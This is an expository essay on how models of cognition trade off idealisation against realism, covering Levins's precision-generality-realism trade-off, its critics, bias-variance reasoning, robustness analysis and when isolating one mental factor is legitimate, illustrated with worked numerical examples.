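# Idealised and Realistic Models of Cognition and Intelligence

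## What it means to simplify a model of the mind

A model of the mind is a simplified stand-in for some part of thinking, such as remembering a list, recognising a face or planning a journey. It can be a set of equations, a computer program or a description of an imaginary reasoner. Psychologists, economists, neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers all build such models because a whole mind is too complex to describe exactly. Some researchers isolate one small part and describe it as precisely as they can. Others try to include more of the mind so that the model still resembles thinking as people experience it, and they often accept a less precise description to do so.

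A gardener has a tall, thin-stemmed plant in a windy spot. She pushes a stake into the soil beside it and ties the stem to the stake with string. Almost anyone who watches her understands why.

Suppose a researcher wants to model that understanding and starts with the forces on the stem. She treats the wind as a single sideways push *F* at height *h*, and the stem as a rod fixed in the ground. The bending effect at the foot of the stem is then *Fh*. A string tied at a lower height *s*, pulling back with a force *T*, reduces this to *Fh* − *Ts*, while the bending effect at the knot is *F*(*h* − *s*). The plant survives if both values stay below the one at which the stem snaps. With a push of 2 newtons at 50 centimetres, the bending effect at the foot of the unsupported stem is 1 newton-metre. If a string at 40 centimetres pulls back with 2 newtons, the bending effect is only 0.2 newton-metres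 at both the foot and the knot. Anyone can check this arithmetic or redo it with the knot at a different height.

The gardener knows many things that are not in these formulas. She knows that string can be tied, that the loop has to go round both the plant and the stake, that a stake merely stood on the soil would fall over, and that a cobweb would not hold the plant. The formulas contain a *T* for the pull of the string, but a person has to connect the word "cobweb" with a very small *T*. The formulas also do not show that a heavy rock might serve instead of a stake. The gardener can work such things out on the spot, and most people would count that as part of understanding what she did.

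### Abstraction, idealisation, approximation and isolation

How much these omissions matter depends on what the model represents. Philosophers of science call this the target, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes as a selected part or aspect of the world. The garden example has two possible targets that are easy to confuse, the plant and the gardener's understanding. The formulas model the plant quite well, and the missing cobweb doesn't matter for that purpose. As a model of the gardener's understanding, they are at best a proposal about one thing she knows, roughly how pushes and pulls balance, and the missing knots and cobwebs show how little of the rest they cover.

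A modeller *abstracts* when she leaves out a feature of the target without putting anything false in its place. A list of the gardener's steps in order (choose a stake, push it in, loop the string, tie it) omits how long each step takes her, but everything on it is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers use the word only for descriptions that are true as far as they go, while others allow an abstraction to be false, for instance when it neglects a factor that has an effect. Suppose a model predicts how well the gardener will tie her fiftieth knot of the day and leaves out tiredness. This is arguably more than an omission, since the prediction only makes sense if tiredness makes no difference. The first usage is tidier, and it counts such a case as idealisation.

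An *idealisation* is a falsehood that a modeller deliberately introduces about the thing being modelled. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines it as "the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories". Economists idealise when they assume that buyers know everything and reason perfectly. A psychologist idealises when she models a gardener as having unlimited memory, so that the gardener never forgets which plants he has already tied.

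*Approximation* is inexact too, but it works differently. Norton (2011), in *Approximation and Idealization*, keeps the word for an inexact description of the target itself, and speaks of idealisation when the theorist brings in another system, whose properties then describe the target inexactly. Fitts's law is a psychological example of approximation. Kording, Blohm and colleagues (2020), in *Appreciating the variety of goals in computational neuroscience*, cite it as a compact description of how people trade speed against precision when they move a hand. In its usual form, the time a person needs to reach a button is

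*t* = *a* + *b* log₂(2*D*/*W*),

where *D* is the distance to the button, *W* is its width, and *a* and *b* are numbers that the researcher fits to the measured times. Doubling the distance adds *b* seconds, and so does halving the width. Real movements scatter around the formula, but the formula is still about a real hand.

The gardener with unlimited memory is an imaginary person who stands in for the real one, and she has peculiarities of her own. She would never label a plant to remind herself what it was, so a theorist who studied only her would have no reason to expect labels in gardens. Norton warns that in physics, systems built by taking a quantity to its limit can have unexpected and even inconsistent properties. The same caution seems to apply to unlimited memory.

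To *isolate* is to model one part or factor as if the rest were absent or constant. The philosopher Grüne-Yanoff, writing about the work of Uskali Mäki, distinguishes two ways of isolating. Omission leaves some factors out altogether, while idealisation changes a parameter to a false value, typically zero or infinity. Someone who models how people remember a route might leave distraction out, or include a rate of distraction and set it to zero. Both models isolate remembering, but only the second has a parameter for distraction that a later researcher can raise.

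Isolation of this kind resembles what an experimenter does. A psychologist shuts the laboratory door to keep out noise from the corridor, while a theorist assumes the noise is zero. According to Grüne-Yanoff, Mäki holds that the two methods share a logical structure but differ in what they can establish. In this case, noise may still get through a thin door and disturb the psychologist's results, whereas the theorist has excluded it by assumption.

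Most models combine several of these operations. The formulas for the stem leave out the colour of the leaves, which is abstraction, and represent a gusty wind as one steady push, which is idealisation.

### Four meanings of "realistic"

Critics often call simplified models of thinking unrealistic, but they mean different things by it. Some mean that the model includes too few causes. By that standard, a researcher makes her model of a gardener more realistic whenever she adds another cause, such as stiff fingers, poor eyesight or the price of string.

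Another complaint is that the model gets the causal structure wrong, which adding causes may not fix. Mäki's *Isolation, idealization and truth in economics* (1994) challenges the common view that a good model cannot be true because it is a simplification. It distinguishes the whole truth, a complete description, from a true description of what is essential, which a theorist reaches by isolation. The price of string belongs to the whole truth about the gardener, but it probably has no part in how she works out that a cobweb will not do.

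Some researchers want a model to predict behaviour accurately, a goal that Kording and colleagues call behavioural realism. A model can do this without capturing any of the causal structure that produces the behaviour. A table of a thousand people's answers to questions about cobwebs, rubber bands and rocks would predict the next person's answers fairly well, but it would not explain how she arrives at them.

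"Realistic" can also describe the task. Tying up a plant in a real garden is a natural task, unlike pressing a key whenever a dot moves, even if the model of the key-pressing is good. Kording and colleagues mention this sense only briefly, in an example from their own work. Gunnar Blohm explains eye movements with linear systems, a standard piece of engineering mathematics, and cares about behaviour, mathematical simplicity and the real-world relevance of the task. Konrad Kording has used the same mathematics but cared most about whether the model is the optimal solution to a computational problem.

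The same group surveyed 113 modellers, who scored 251 of their own papers on twelve possible goals. Interpretability scored highest on average and clinical relevance lowest. Three underlying dimensions captured only 51 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the group attributes the rest to individual preference. The survey was informal and its sample was small and not random, so the results may not represent the field. They do lend some support to the group's suggestion that many disputes over a model's merit are really about goals.

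Their list of goals also includes two kinds of biological realism. Microscopic realism concerns synapses and cells, and macroscopic realism concerns brain areas and networks. A modeller who pursues either kind assumes that she can sufficiently separate her chosen scale from the other. So a neuroscientist who asks for more realism in this sense is still isolating one scale.

In arguments about method, *realism* is most useful when it means how much of the target's causal structure a model both includes and represents correctly. Under this definition, predicting accurately and using natural tasks are separate virtues.

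### Common-sense fidelity and common-sense knowledge

A model can also be judged by its *common-sense fidelity*, which is how far it keeps what people ordinarily assume about thinking, knowing and being intelligent. They assume, for example, that someone who understands a trick can adapt it, that thinking takes time, and that a person can know something but fail to recall it. A model that keeps little of this may strike people as having nothing to do with thinking as they know it.

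Common-sense fidelity is a property of a model, and one judges it by comparing the model with the ordinary idea of a mind. It is different from *common-sense knowledge*, which a person or a machine has. This is the everyday knowledge of things and people that nobody has to learn formally, such as the fact that one can pull with string but not push with it. In *Commonsense Reasoning*, Davis (2012) defines common sense as the knowledge of the world that every schoolchild has and the methods for drawing obvious inferences from it. The example of the gardener and her stake is also his.

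A model can contain everyday knowledge without matching the ordinary idea of a mental ability, and vice versa. A database might hold a million true sentences about string, stakes and wind, but people would still hesitate to call it a model of understanding if it could only look sentences up. A model of a person memorising random digits might include effort, lapses of attention and gradual forgetting, which are all part of the ordinary idea of remembering, yet contain no everyday knowledge.

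A model can be faithful to the ordinary idea of a mind and still be unrealistic, because that idea can be mistaken. Many people believe that they see a whole scene in detail at a glance, but then fail to notice a large change in it. A vision scientist who gives up that belief can build a model that is less faithful to common sense but more accurate about the causes of perception.

### Three reasons to distort

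Weisberg sorts idealisations by modellers' reasons for distorting the target. In *Galilean* idealisation, modellers distort the target to make a problem solvable, and intend to remove the distortions as their methods improve. In *minimalist* idealisation, they keep only the causes that make a difference to what they want to explain, and feel no obligation to restore the others. In *multiple-models* idealisation, they build several models of one target, which may contradict each other, because no single model serves all their purposes. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that each type has its own justification, so a criticism of one may not apply to the others.

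The reasons can be hard to separate in a real case. Integrated information theory ties conscious experience to how far the parts of a system act on one another as an indivisible whole. Its supporters illustrate it with toy models, which are very simple, strongly idealised models built to make one mechanism clear. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, describes the typical one as a network of three to six units, each either on or off. The networks are small partly out of necessity. Six such units have 64 possible joint states and twenty have more than a million, and the number of subsystems and of ways to divide them also grows exponentially. But Albantakis also values small networks because they let a reader see what the theory's terms mean. If computers became fast enough to apply the theory to a whole brain, a minimalist would still keep the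 toy networks for this reason, whereas a Galilean idealiser would no longer need them.

Albantakis also reports a worry about toy models. Many researchers suspect that consciousness needs complexity, and if they are right, a model that is simple by design may leave out what it was meant to model.

A modeller who uses Galilean idealisation needs to explain how the distortions can later be removed. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* attributes to the philosopher Ernan McMullin the view that modellers may use idealisations to make a model tractable as long as scientists can, at least in principle, replace them as science progresses. The exact requirement is still disputed. Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that the standard philosophical account of this replacement is itself too idealised, and they propose a more permissive one based on how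 physicists work.

### Marr's levels

A modeller leaves out some details simply by choosing what sort of description to give, before making any false assumption. The neuroscientist David Marr set out the usual scheme for classifying such descriptions in *Vision* (1982). One can describe a system that processes information by what it computes and why, by the procedure and internal representations it uses, or by the hardware that carries out the procedure.

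When a shopkeeper adds up a bill in her head, a description at the level of computation is that she produces the sum of the prices, because that is what the customer owes. This description also fits a cash register, and it leaves out how long she takes and where she tends to make mistakes. A description of her procedure might be that she rounds each price up and subtracts the excess at the end, which would explain some of her mistakes. It would leave out her nerve cells, so it could not explain how alcohol affects her arithmetic. A complete wiring diagram of her brain would include the cells, but someone could study it for years without discovering that it had anything to do with prices.

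Used as a model of the gardener, the formulas for the plant would be at the computational level. They describe the balance of forces that her judgement ought to take into account, but not whether she pictures the stem bending, remembers a plant she lost last spring, or follows a rule her father taught her.

The formulas also give exact numbers, partly because they leave out knots, cobwebs and rocks. Perhaps a researcher could add these later, piece by piece, without changing the formulas. Or perhaps a person's understanding of pushes and pulls depends so much on her experience of string and soil that the formulas describe something she never had in that form. Every model that isolates a part of thinking, from the perfectly rational agent to the neural network, raises the question of what a researcher loses when she makes that part exact by separating it from the rest of the mind.

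## Whether precision, generality and realism must be traded against each other

Ecologists and psychologists face the same choice when they build models, and philosophers who discuss it usually start from an ecologist's paper, *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). Levins claimed that no manageable model can maximise generality, realism and precision at once. A model is general to the extent that it applies to many targets, actual or possible. It is realistic to the extent that it captures the target's causal structure. It is precise to the extent that its description pins down its values, so "a learning rate of 0.30" is more precise than "a learning rate between 0 and 1". Levins did not define the three terms, which caused much of the later dispute.

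### The brute force model

Levins began by rejecting models that mirror the whole system one to one, which he called the naive, brute force approach. He guessed that modelling several species that age, compete and evolve in a changing environment this way would take about a hundred simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of parameters, the numbers a researcher has to measure or fix before a model gives any results.

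He thought this would fail however hard people worked at it. There are too many parameters, some of them still only vaguely defined, and many would take a lifetime each to measure. The equations can't be solved analytically, and they were too much for even the good computers of 1966. Even if someone did solve them, the answer would be a huge expression of sums and products of parameters that would mean nothing to the reader.

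All of this also applies to minds. Suppose a psychologist wants to predict how a boy will learn a piano piece, and she decides to include everything that matters: his sleep, hand span, mood and fondness for the teacher. Fondness has no known unit of measurement. She might also need years to find out how it interacts with sleep, which is too long to make the prediction before he has learned the piece or given up.

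The objection about computers is now the weakest. Researchers routinely solve far larger systems of equations numerically, and *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) lists better climate forecasts and the prediction of protein structures among the successes of extremely complex models. But a faster computer does not measure the boy's fondness for his teacher or help the psychologist understand a result with hundreds of interacting terms.

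### Giving up one virtue

Levins described three ways biologists of his time simplified their models. Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They kept the few parameters that matter to one organism over a short period, measured them fairly accurately, and produced testable numerical predictions for that situation.

Physicists who had moved into biology tended to give up realism. Their predator-prey equations were general and precise, but left out time lags, the animals' physiological state and the effect of crowding on a species' own population growth. They hoped, as physicists do when they ignore friction, that the false assumptions would mostly cancel out, and that they could use any mismatch with nature to decide what to add next.

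Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur preferred to give up precision. They made assumptions only about whether a curve rises or falls, or which way it bends, and drew similarly qualitative conclusions, such as that one sort of environment favours more specialised species than another.

Psychology has rough counterparts. A researcher can fit a model closely to one typist's keystrokes, or write exact equations for a perfectly rational chooser, though no real person is perfectly rational. She can also claim that people remember more when they spread practice over several days than when they do it in one sitting, without specifying how much more.

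A model without numbers may sound too weak to be useful, but it can support definite conclusions. In *loop analysis*, a method that Levins developed, the modeller records only whether each factor raises or lowers each other factor. Justus (2005), in *Qualitative Scientific Modeling and Loop Analysis*, treats it as a case of giving up precision for generality and realism. Take an invented example. Let *E* be how far a student's effort is above its usual level, and *F* how far her fatigue is above its usual level. Effort raises fatigue, fatigue lowers effort, and fatigue also fades by itself:

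d*E*/d*t* = −*bF*

d*F*/d*t* = *cE* − *aF*

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are positive numbers that nobody has measured. A system described by a pair of equations like this returns to its resting point after a disturbance if the factors' effects on themselves add up to a negative number (here −*a*) and the determinant is positive (here *bc*). Both conditions hold whatever the sizes of *a*, *b* and *c*, so a student who overworks for a week will drift back to her usual level. If fatigue instead makes her panic and work harder, the determinant becomes −*bc*, and her effort and fatigue move further and further from normal, again whatever the sizes. The analysis doesn't show how many days either process takes.

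### A model that seems to improve in every respect

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) set out to make Levins's claim exact enough to test. They call one model more general than another if it applies to more real-world systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more independent variables known to have an effect. They call a model precise if it gives point predictions (single numbers) for its outputs.

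They then looked at cases in which one model is a limiting case of another. The simplest equation for a growing population is

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*,

where *N* is the number of individuals and *r* is the rate at which each of them adds to the population. A longer equation includes crowding:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN* + α*N*².

If α is zero, the longer equation turns into the shorter one, so it applies to all the same populations, and to crowded ones too. It also includes an extra factor, and once someone fills in the numbers, it gives point predictions just as the shorter one does. By these definitions, a modeller who moves to the longer equation gains generality and realism without losing precision, so no trade-off seems necessary.

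Levins (1993) replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that his claim was about maximising the three virtues, not about whether they could all increase together. Denying that they could would be absurd, since anyone can make a model worse in all three respects and then undo the damage. He pictured the models available at a given time as points in a region of a graph, with one virtue on each axis. A modeller who starts with a poor model near the origin can improve on both virtues, but once she reaches the edge of the region, she can gain on one only by losing on the other. A single model would be best on both only if the region were a rectangle with a corner at the top right, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who believed it was.

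This means the counterexample does not refute the trade-off, because both growth equations could lie well inside the region. But it does not show that models at the edge must give up some of one quality to gain more of another. Levins's main evidence for that is a rhetorical question, which asks why anyone would ever stop adding terms to an equation if doing so always improved generality, realism and precision.

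He also argued that the longer equation contains the shorter one only on paper. Mathematically, zero is a number like any other, but a biologist tests whether α differs from zero, and never whether it differs from −0.017, because even the slightest crowding changes the eventual outcome. If *r* is 0.1 and α is zero, the population grows without limit. If α is −0.001, it stops growing at 100 individuals, and if α is −0.000001, it stops at 100,000. A modeller who adds a factor also has to look for it, think about it, and perhaps exclude it by experiment. Likewise, a modeller who includes a rate of distraction in the model of remembering a route, even if it is set to zero, has to find out what distraction is and when it is absent.

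Levins thought the definitions were too rigid too. Precision comes in degrees. A diagram of which factors affect which is less precise than an equation with symbols, which is less precise than an equation with numbers. Realism can increase without any new variable, for example when a modeller drops a false assumption of symmetry or restricts the model to cases it fits. Bacteriologists use the equation *rN* only for the phase when a colony grows unhindered, where it is realistic enough.

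Odenbaugh (2002), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs and Theoretical Population Biology*, gives what seems the best account of the disagreement. Orzack and Sober look for a necessary relation between formal properties of models, whereas Levins was writing about how people build models with limited time, instruments and capacity to understand. Both sides could then be right. Logic does not rule out the ideal model, but a biologist may still be unable to build it or use it. Because these limits are practical, they can change, and some have changed since 1966 as computers have improved.

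### A trade-off that better tools would not remove

John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg, in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building* (2009), ask whether some limits would remain whatever tools a modeller had. They distinguish three relations between two virtues of a model. In a *strict* trade-off, raising either virtue lowers the other. In an *increase* trade-off, a modeller cannot raise both at once, but may be able to raise one without lowering the other. In a *Levins* trade-off, she cannot maximise both at once, but may be able to raise both up to a point. Levins's region with a sloping edge illustrates only a Levins trade-off, so a poor model can still improve in every respect.

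Their proof concerns precision and generality, and it is easy to follow with an example from the psychology of learning. In a common model of learning by trial and error, a person expects a reward *V*, receives a reward *R*, and revises her expectation by a fraction α of the surprise (this α has nothing to do with crowding):

new *V* = *V* + α(*R* − *V*).

The fraction α is her learning rate. Someone who expects 50 pence and receives 100 will expect 65 next time if her rate is 0.30, and only 55 if it is 0.10. Suppose that four people have rates of 0.10, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.38. These numbers are invented. A psychologist can describe the learning rate more or less precisely:

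| Description of the learning rate | Range of rates that fit | How many of the four people fit |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 4 |
| 0.30 ± 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 3 |
| 0.30 ± 0.09 | 0.21 to 0.39 | 3 |
| 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.29 to 0.31 | 1 |

Each range in the table lies inside the one above it. Any possible person who fits a narrower description therefore fits the wider ones too. But some possible people fit only the wider one. Someone with a rate of 0.395, for instance, fits 0.30 ± 0.10 and does not fit 0.30 ± 0.09. That is essentially the whole proof. A modeller who makes a description more precise and changes nothing else loses some possible targets and gains none, and if she makes it less precise she gains some and loses none. Precision and generality over possible targets are in a strict trade-off. (Each range contains infinitely many numbers, so "fewer possible targets" has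 to mean that one set lies wholly inside the other. Counting would not separate them.)

Generality over actual targets, by contrast, need not fall when precision rises. When the psychologist narrows 0.30 ± 0.10 to 0.30 ± 0.09, she still covers three of her four people, because none of them has a rate in the parts of the range she removed. The trade-off here is an increase trade-off rather than a strict one, because narrowing the range can never add a person, so precision and generality cannot increase together.

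How much the trade-off limits her depends on how alike the people are. If all four had a rate of exactly 0.30, she could state that number with full precision and full generality over the people who exist. With four different rates, an exact number covers one person at most. Electrons are all alike, but psychologists' subjects seldom are, so the trade-off probably matters more to psychologists than to most scientists.

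The condition that nothing else changes is a strong one. If the psychologist may also move the centre of the range, she can sometimes gain both precision and generality, since 0.18 ± 0.05 covers none of the four people and the much narrower 0.30 ± 0.01 covers one. She must also keep the same standard of fit. If she lets a description fit anyone whose rate is within 0.10 of it, the exact number 0.30 covers three people again. And the limit applies only to a single description. The formula for revising *V* is very general when α is left open, and she can fit it to each person in turn to get four precise models.

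Critics might find the result close to a truism. Orzack and Sober had already noted that a model with its numbers filled in is less general than the same model without them, and called the point trivial. Levins replied that filling in the numbers is only the last step in a long series, and that a modeller loses generality at each one. The proof supports him at least for the steps that narrow a range. To learn how much generality is lost at each step, the modeller has to measure people.

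### Precision against realism

The proof does not concern realism. All the descriptions in the table attribute the same causal structure to the learner, in which she revises a single expectation by a fraction of her surprise. That structure may be right or quite wrong, however precisely α is specified. A description could in principle be both complete and exact, but it would apply only to one person on one afternoon.

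Levins expected precision and realism to conflict for practical reasons. Modellers usually start with the variables they know best, so the ones they add later tend to be harder to measure. His example is physiology, where a realistic model now has to include emotional states. In many models, adding interacting parameters also makes the outcome more sensitive to each one, so small measurement errors lead to large prediction errors. He noted in 1993 that the very large models of epidemics and the world economy had not made conspicuously more precise predictions than simpler ones.

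Extra detail can even make a model less realistic. Levins points out that "plants need nutrients" is general and true. If a modeller replaces "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium, she names two real causes but misleads by omitting nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. Similarly, if a psychologist replaces "motivation" with hunger and fear of embarrassment, readers could reasonably assume that these are the motives that matter and overlook others, such as curiosity.

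### Data that exist and uses that are wide

A modeller may be satisfied with a model's precision, generality and realism and still have a model that nobody can test. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, argues that the debate has concentrated on how models represent their targets and neglected what modellers have available to work with. Modellers want to compare a model's parameters and predictions with available measurements, and they also want to apply the model in many different situations. Achieving one aim tends to make the other harder, because scientists take measurements in particular places, at particular scales and over short periods. In ecology, for example, ten years counts as a long study, though the patterns of interest may take a century.

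One of Rice's cases is Kenneth Wilson's work on a beetle that lays its eggs on seeds. The larvae burrow in and feed for about twenty-six days, so each extra egg on a seed means more competition for food. Biologists had several models of how many eggs a female should lay. Wilson ran eight experiments to choose between them, including tests of how crowding affects an adult's weight, how a female's weight affects how many eggs she lays, and how long laying takes. He could then compare the models with measurements at almost every point. But all the measurements came from one population of one species, and the fitted models can't easily be applied to other animals.

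The statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher represented fitness by a single number, the rate at which the bearers of a trait increase or decrease, and derived a theorem that he could apply to any evolving population. He admitted that biologists would always lack the information to calculate the genetic changes actually under way in a population, partly because the possible genotypes, each with its own rate, would often outnumber the organisms.

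Rice gives two reasons to distinguish this conflict from the one between precision and generality. A modeller can specify a parameter to four decimal places and still have no way to measure it. And a scientist can apply a model to a system that does not satisfy the model's assumptions, as chemists do with the ideal gas law. Rice therefore counts a model as widely applicable if people can use it in many cases, whether or not it is true of all of them. This fits Rice's argument elsewhere that a model can be useful while badly distorting causes.

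Rice claims only that these trade-offs tend to occur. In the physics of materials, some quantities at a scale between the atom and the visible object are stable enough to measure with X-rays or neutrons, and largely independent of the finer details that distinguish one material from another. A model built on them can therefore use measurable quantities and still apply to many materials. Fitts's law may be a similar case in psychology. Distance, width and time are easy to measure, and the formula works for fingers, styluses and computer mice. Psychologists cannot assume that a quantity like curiosity will be as easy to measure or as independent of detail.

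### When extra parameters make predictions worse

There is also a statistical reason to leave true things out of a model, even when a researcher could measure them. Statisticians divide a model's expected error into parts. *Bias* is systematic error, such as the error that arises when the model's form is too simple for the facts. *Variance* is error that arises because the model picks up chance features of the data, and so would have come out differently with another sample. The expected squared error of an estimate is

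(bias)² + variance,

and a prediction of a new observation has some unavoidable noise on top. A more flexible model usually has less bias and more variance.

The four learners show how this can favour a false model. Suppose the psychologist estimates each person's learning rate from a short session, and her estimates are right on average but typically off by 0.15. If she gives each person a separate rate, there is no bias, and the expected squared error is 0.15², or 0.0225. If she instead assumes that all four people learn at the same rate and uses the average of her estimates, the chance errors partly cancel and the variance falls to a quarter, about 0.0056. This adds bias, because the people's true rates differ. Those rates average 0.2575, and their mean squared distance from that average is about 0.0104. The total expected squared error is then about 0.0160, so the single rate gives better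 estimates on average than the separate rates, even though she knows it is wrong.

The shared rate's advantage disappears with better data. If longer sessions bring the typical error down to 0.05, the separate rates have an expected squared error of 0.0025 and the shared rate one of about 0.0110. The two methods break even at a typical error of roughly 0.12. How much adding a parameter for realism helps or harms prediction therefore depends on how much data there is to estimate it.

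Large neural networks, which are programs with a great many adjustable numbers called weights, can predict well even when they have more parameters than data points. Many modellers had long concluded that any such model must predict badly. Dubova and colleagues list the benefits of having more parameters than data among the surprising recent findings, and say that such models can be highly robust to noise.

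A small example suggests how this is possible. A model has two weights and predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. It is trained on one data point, in which both inputs and the output are 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this point perfectly, such as 0.5 and 0.5 or 101 and −100. For a new case with inputs 1 and 0.9, the first pair predicts 0.95 and the second predicts 11. The data alone do not determine which pair to use. But the usual training method starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. Because the two inputs in the data point are equal, it always changes both weights by the same amount and so arrives at 0.5 and 0.5. In large networks, too, the training procedure can favour moderate solutions among the many that fit.

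The error of such a network still divides into bias and variance, but variance need not keep rising as a modeller adds weights. Often the error on new cases rises until the network is just large enough to fit all its training data, then falls as the network grows further. Machine-learning researchers call this pattern double descent.

Dubova and colleagues distinguish two kinds of simplicity. A model can be simple because it has few meaningful components, such as causes or mechanisms, or because it is compatible with few patterns of data. A model can be simple in one sense but not the other. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions. Similarly, the number of weights in a network may overstate how flexible it is after training. Researchers who fit large networks to human choices rely on this.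 Such networks can avoid the disadvantage that extra parameters brought in the case of the four learners, but Levins's complaint about solutions that mean nothing to their reader still applies.

### Agreement among false models

If every model gives something up, a scientist may do better with several. Weisberg (2006), in *Forty years of 'the strategy'*, reads Levins's original article as essentially a defence of using multiple idealised models. Levins worried that a result might come from a model's simplifying assumptions rather than from nature. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, a method now known as *robustness analysis*. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," and if the models led to similar results, he called the result a robust theorem.

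His main example is the claim that uncertain environments favour species that can live in a wide range of conditions. One model has two environments, wet and dry. If wet and dry patches lie side by side and every animal visits both, an animal's overall success is its average across the two. If wet and dry years alternate, success multiplies from one generation to the next. In an invented example, a specialist has a success of 1.9 in the wet and 0.1 in the dry, and a generalist has 0.9 in both. With equal amounts of each environment, the specialist's average is 1.0, so it does better among the patches. Over alternating years, its typical growth factor is √(1.9 × 0.1), or about 0.44 per generation, well below the generalist's 0.9.

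Levins's second model gives the same result, although it allows a continuous range of environments and does not fix the shape of the curve relating success to environment. But he noticed that both models calculate what would be best for the population and ignore genetics, so their agreement might have come from those shared assumptions. He therefore added a third model, with one gene in two variants, and the main conclusion still held.

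A contrasting case shows what a fragile result looks like. In a standard equation for growth up to a limit *K*,

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*,

a species that multiplies faster can turn out to have a smaller average population, because in this equation a high *r* also speeds up the crash whenever numbers exceed the limit. Nobody intended that when they defined *r*. Add a term −*px* for deaths from some outside predator, and the population settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), which rises with *r*. With *K* at 1,000 and *p* at 0.1, it settles at 500 if *r* is 0.2 and at 800 if *r* is 0.5. Levins concluded that nobody could assert the original result as a biological fact.

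Orzack and Sober objected to treating agreement among models as proof that a result is true. If a scientist knows that one of several models is true, and all of them imply a result, then the result is true. But if she knows that they are all false, or doesn't know whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing. According to Levins, Orzack and Sober also worried that the method offered a way to reach the truth without observation.

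Levins replied that they had treated each model as simply true or false, when it has parts. Call the shared core *C* and the varying simplifications *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on. Suppose that *C* combined with any one of the *V*s implies the result *R*. If the list of *V*s covers every admissible alternative, one of them must hold, and so *C* alone implies *R*. If the list is incomplete, a scientist has only some grounds for confidence, though she has more if she has tried a wider range of simplifications. She uses observation both to choose the core and to test the predictions.

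This answers the objection as far as logic goes, but the method then shows less than the line about lies suggests. Agreement among the models is evidence that the core implies the result, not that the core is true. In *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, Plutynski (2004) calls robustness analysis in evolutionary genetics "if not confirmation, then something near enough". That seems fair where biologists already have good independent reasons to accept the core, as they do with the rules of inheritance. Psychologists less often have such reasons to accept the core of their models.

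Models may also agree only because they share an assumption, a danger Levins saw in his first two models. A psychologist might compare five models of learning, each with a different rule for revising expectations, and find that all five predict the same effect of reward. If all five also assume that the learner notices every reward, the effect may depend on that assumption. She can check this by building a sixth model in which attention lapses. If the effect remains, she has less reason to suspect the assumption, but she still has to test the prediction by observing people as they learn.

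## When it is legitimate to study one part in isolation

A psychologist who leaves attention out of her model of learning assumes that learning works in much the same way whether or not attention is steady. She might defend this assumption with one of several claims about people, any of which could be wrong. Learning and attention may make separate contributions to behaviour, so that she can study each alone and combine the results. Lapses of attention may make no difference to what she wants to explain. Or attention may change so slowly, compared with learning, that she can treat it as fixed for the length of an experiment.

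### Removing disturbances and adding them back

Someone throws a stone horizontally off a 20-metre cliff at 10 metres per second. Galileo's method is to ignore air resistance and treat the stone's vertical and horizontal motions separately. The stone falls as if it had been dropped, which takes about 2 seconds. Meanwhile it moves outwards at a steady 10 metres per second, so it lands about 20 metres from the cliff. Air resistance can then be added for a more accurate answer.

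Ernan McMullin's defence of Galilean idealisation depends on the assumptions that several factors together produce what happens, and that a researcher can remove all but one of them, in a laboratory or by assumption, to find out what the remaining one does alone. It also depends on that factor doing the same thing when the others are present, and on there being a rule for combining the factors' effects. If all this is true, the researcher can work out the behaviour of the whole from studies of its parts.

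Whether it is legitimate to study one factor in isolation depends mainly on the assumption that the factor does the same thing alone as it does alongside others. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that Galilean idealisation presupposes tendencies or capacities in nature, and that these allow scientists to generalise beyond the ideal case. In this sense, coffee would have a capacity to keep people awake if it still pushed towards wakefulness in someone who had also taken a sleeping pill, even if she fell asleep.

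Air resistance shows that the Galilean method works only if a problem is divided into the right factors. The drag on a stone grows roughly with the square of its speed through the air, which depends on both its fall and its outward motion. A stone that is falling fast therefore loses outward speed more quickly than one that moves outwards just as fast without falling. Working out the two motions separately, each with its own drag, would give the wrong answer. The method does work if the factors are the forces of gravity and drag, because these still add.

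Psychologists often don't know which parts to study in isolation. Suppose a proofreader misses 5 errors per page when she is rested and the room is quiet. Noise alone raises this to 9, and tiredness alone raises it to 11. If the two effects add, she should miss 15 when she is tired and the room is noisy. But suppose she misses only 10, because the noise keeps her awake. Noise then adds 4 errors when she is rested and removes 1 when she is tired, so it has no single effect. A researcher can still describe the combined effect of noise and tiredness, but only after measuring them together.

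The number of measurements needed rises quickly when factors can affect each other. Suppose ten factors can each be present or absent. If their contributions add, eleven measurements are enough, one with no factor present and one for each factor alone. If any two factors may also affect each other, the researcher needs 56. If every combination may behave in its own way, she needs to measure all 1,024, so isolating the factors does not reduce the number of measurements.

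Uskali Mäki's conditions for a successful isolation, as quoted in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, are that the factors and mechanisms in the isolated model are real, that the factors significantly affect what the scientist wants to explain, and that they do so through the mechanisms the model depicts. None of these conditions mentions addition. Scientists can agree that a mechanism exists but disagree about its significance. Vromen, in *Theoretical isolation and the dynamics of dispute*, observes that critics of a theory often question whether the isolated mechanism is significant, or whether it is the only significant one. For example, two psychologists might agree that noise distracts proofreaders but disagree about whether it explains much of what proofreaders miss in real offices.

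### Whether anyone can add everything back

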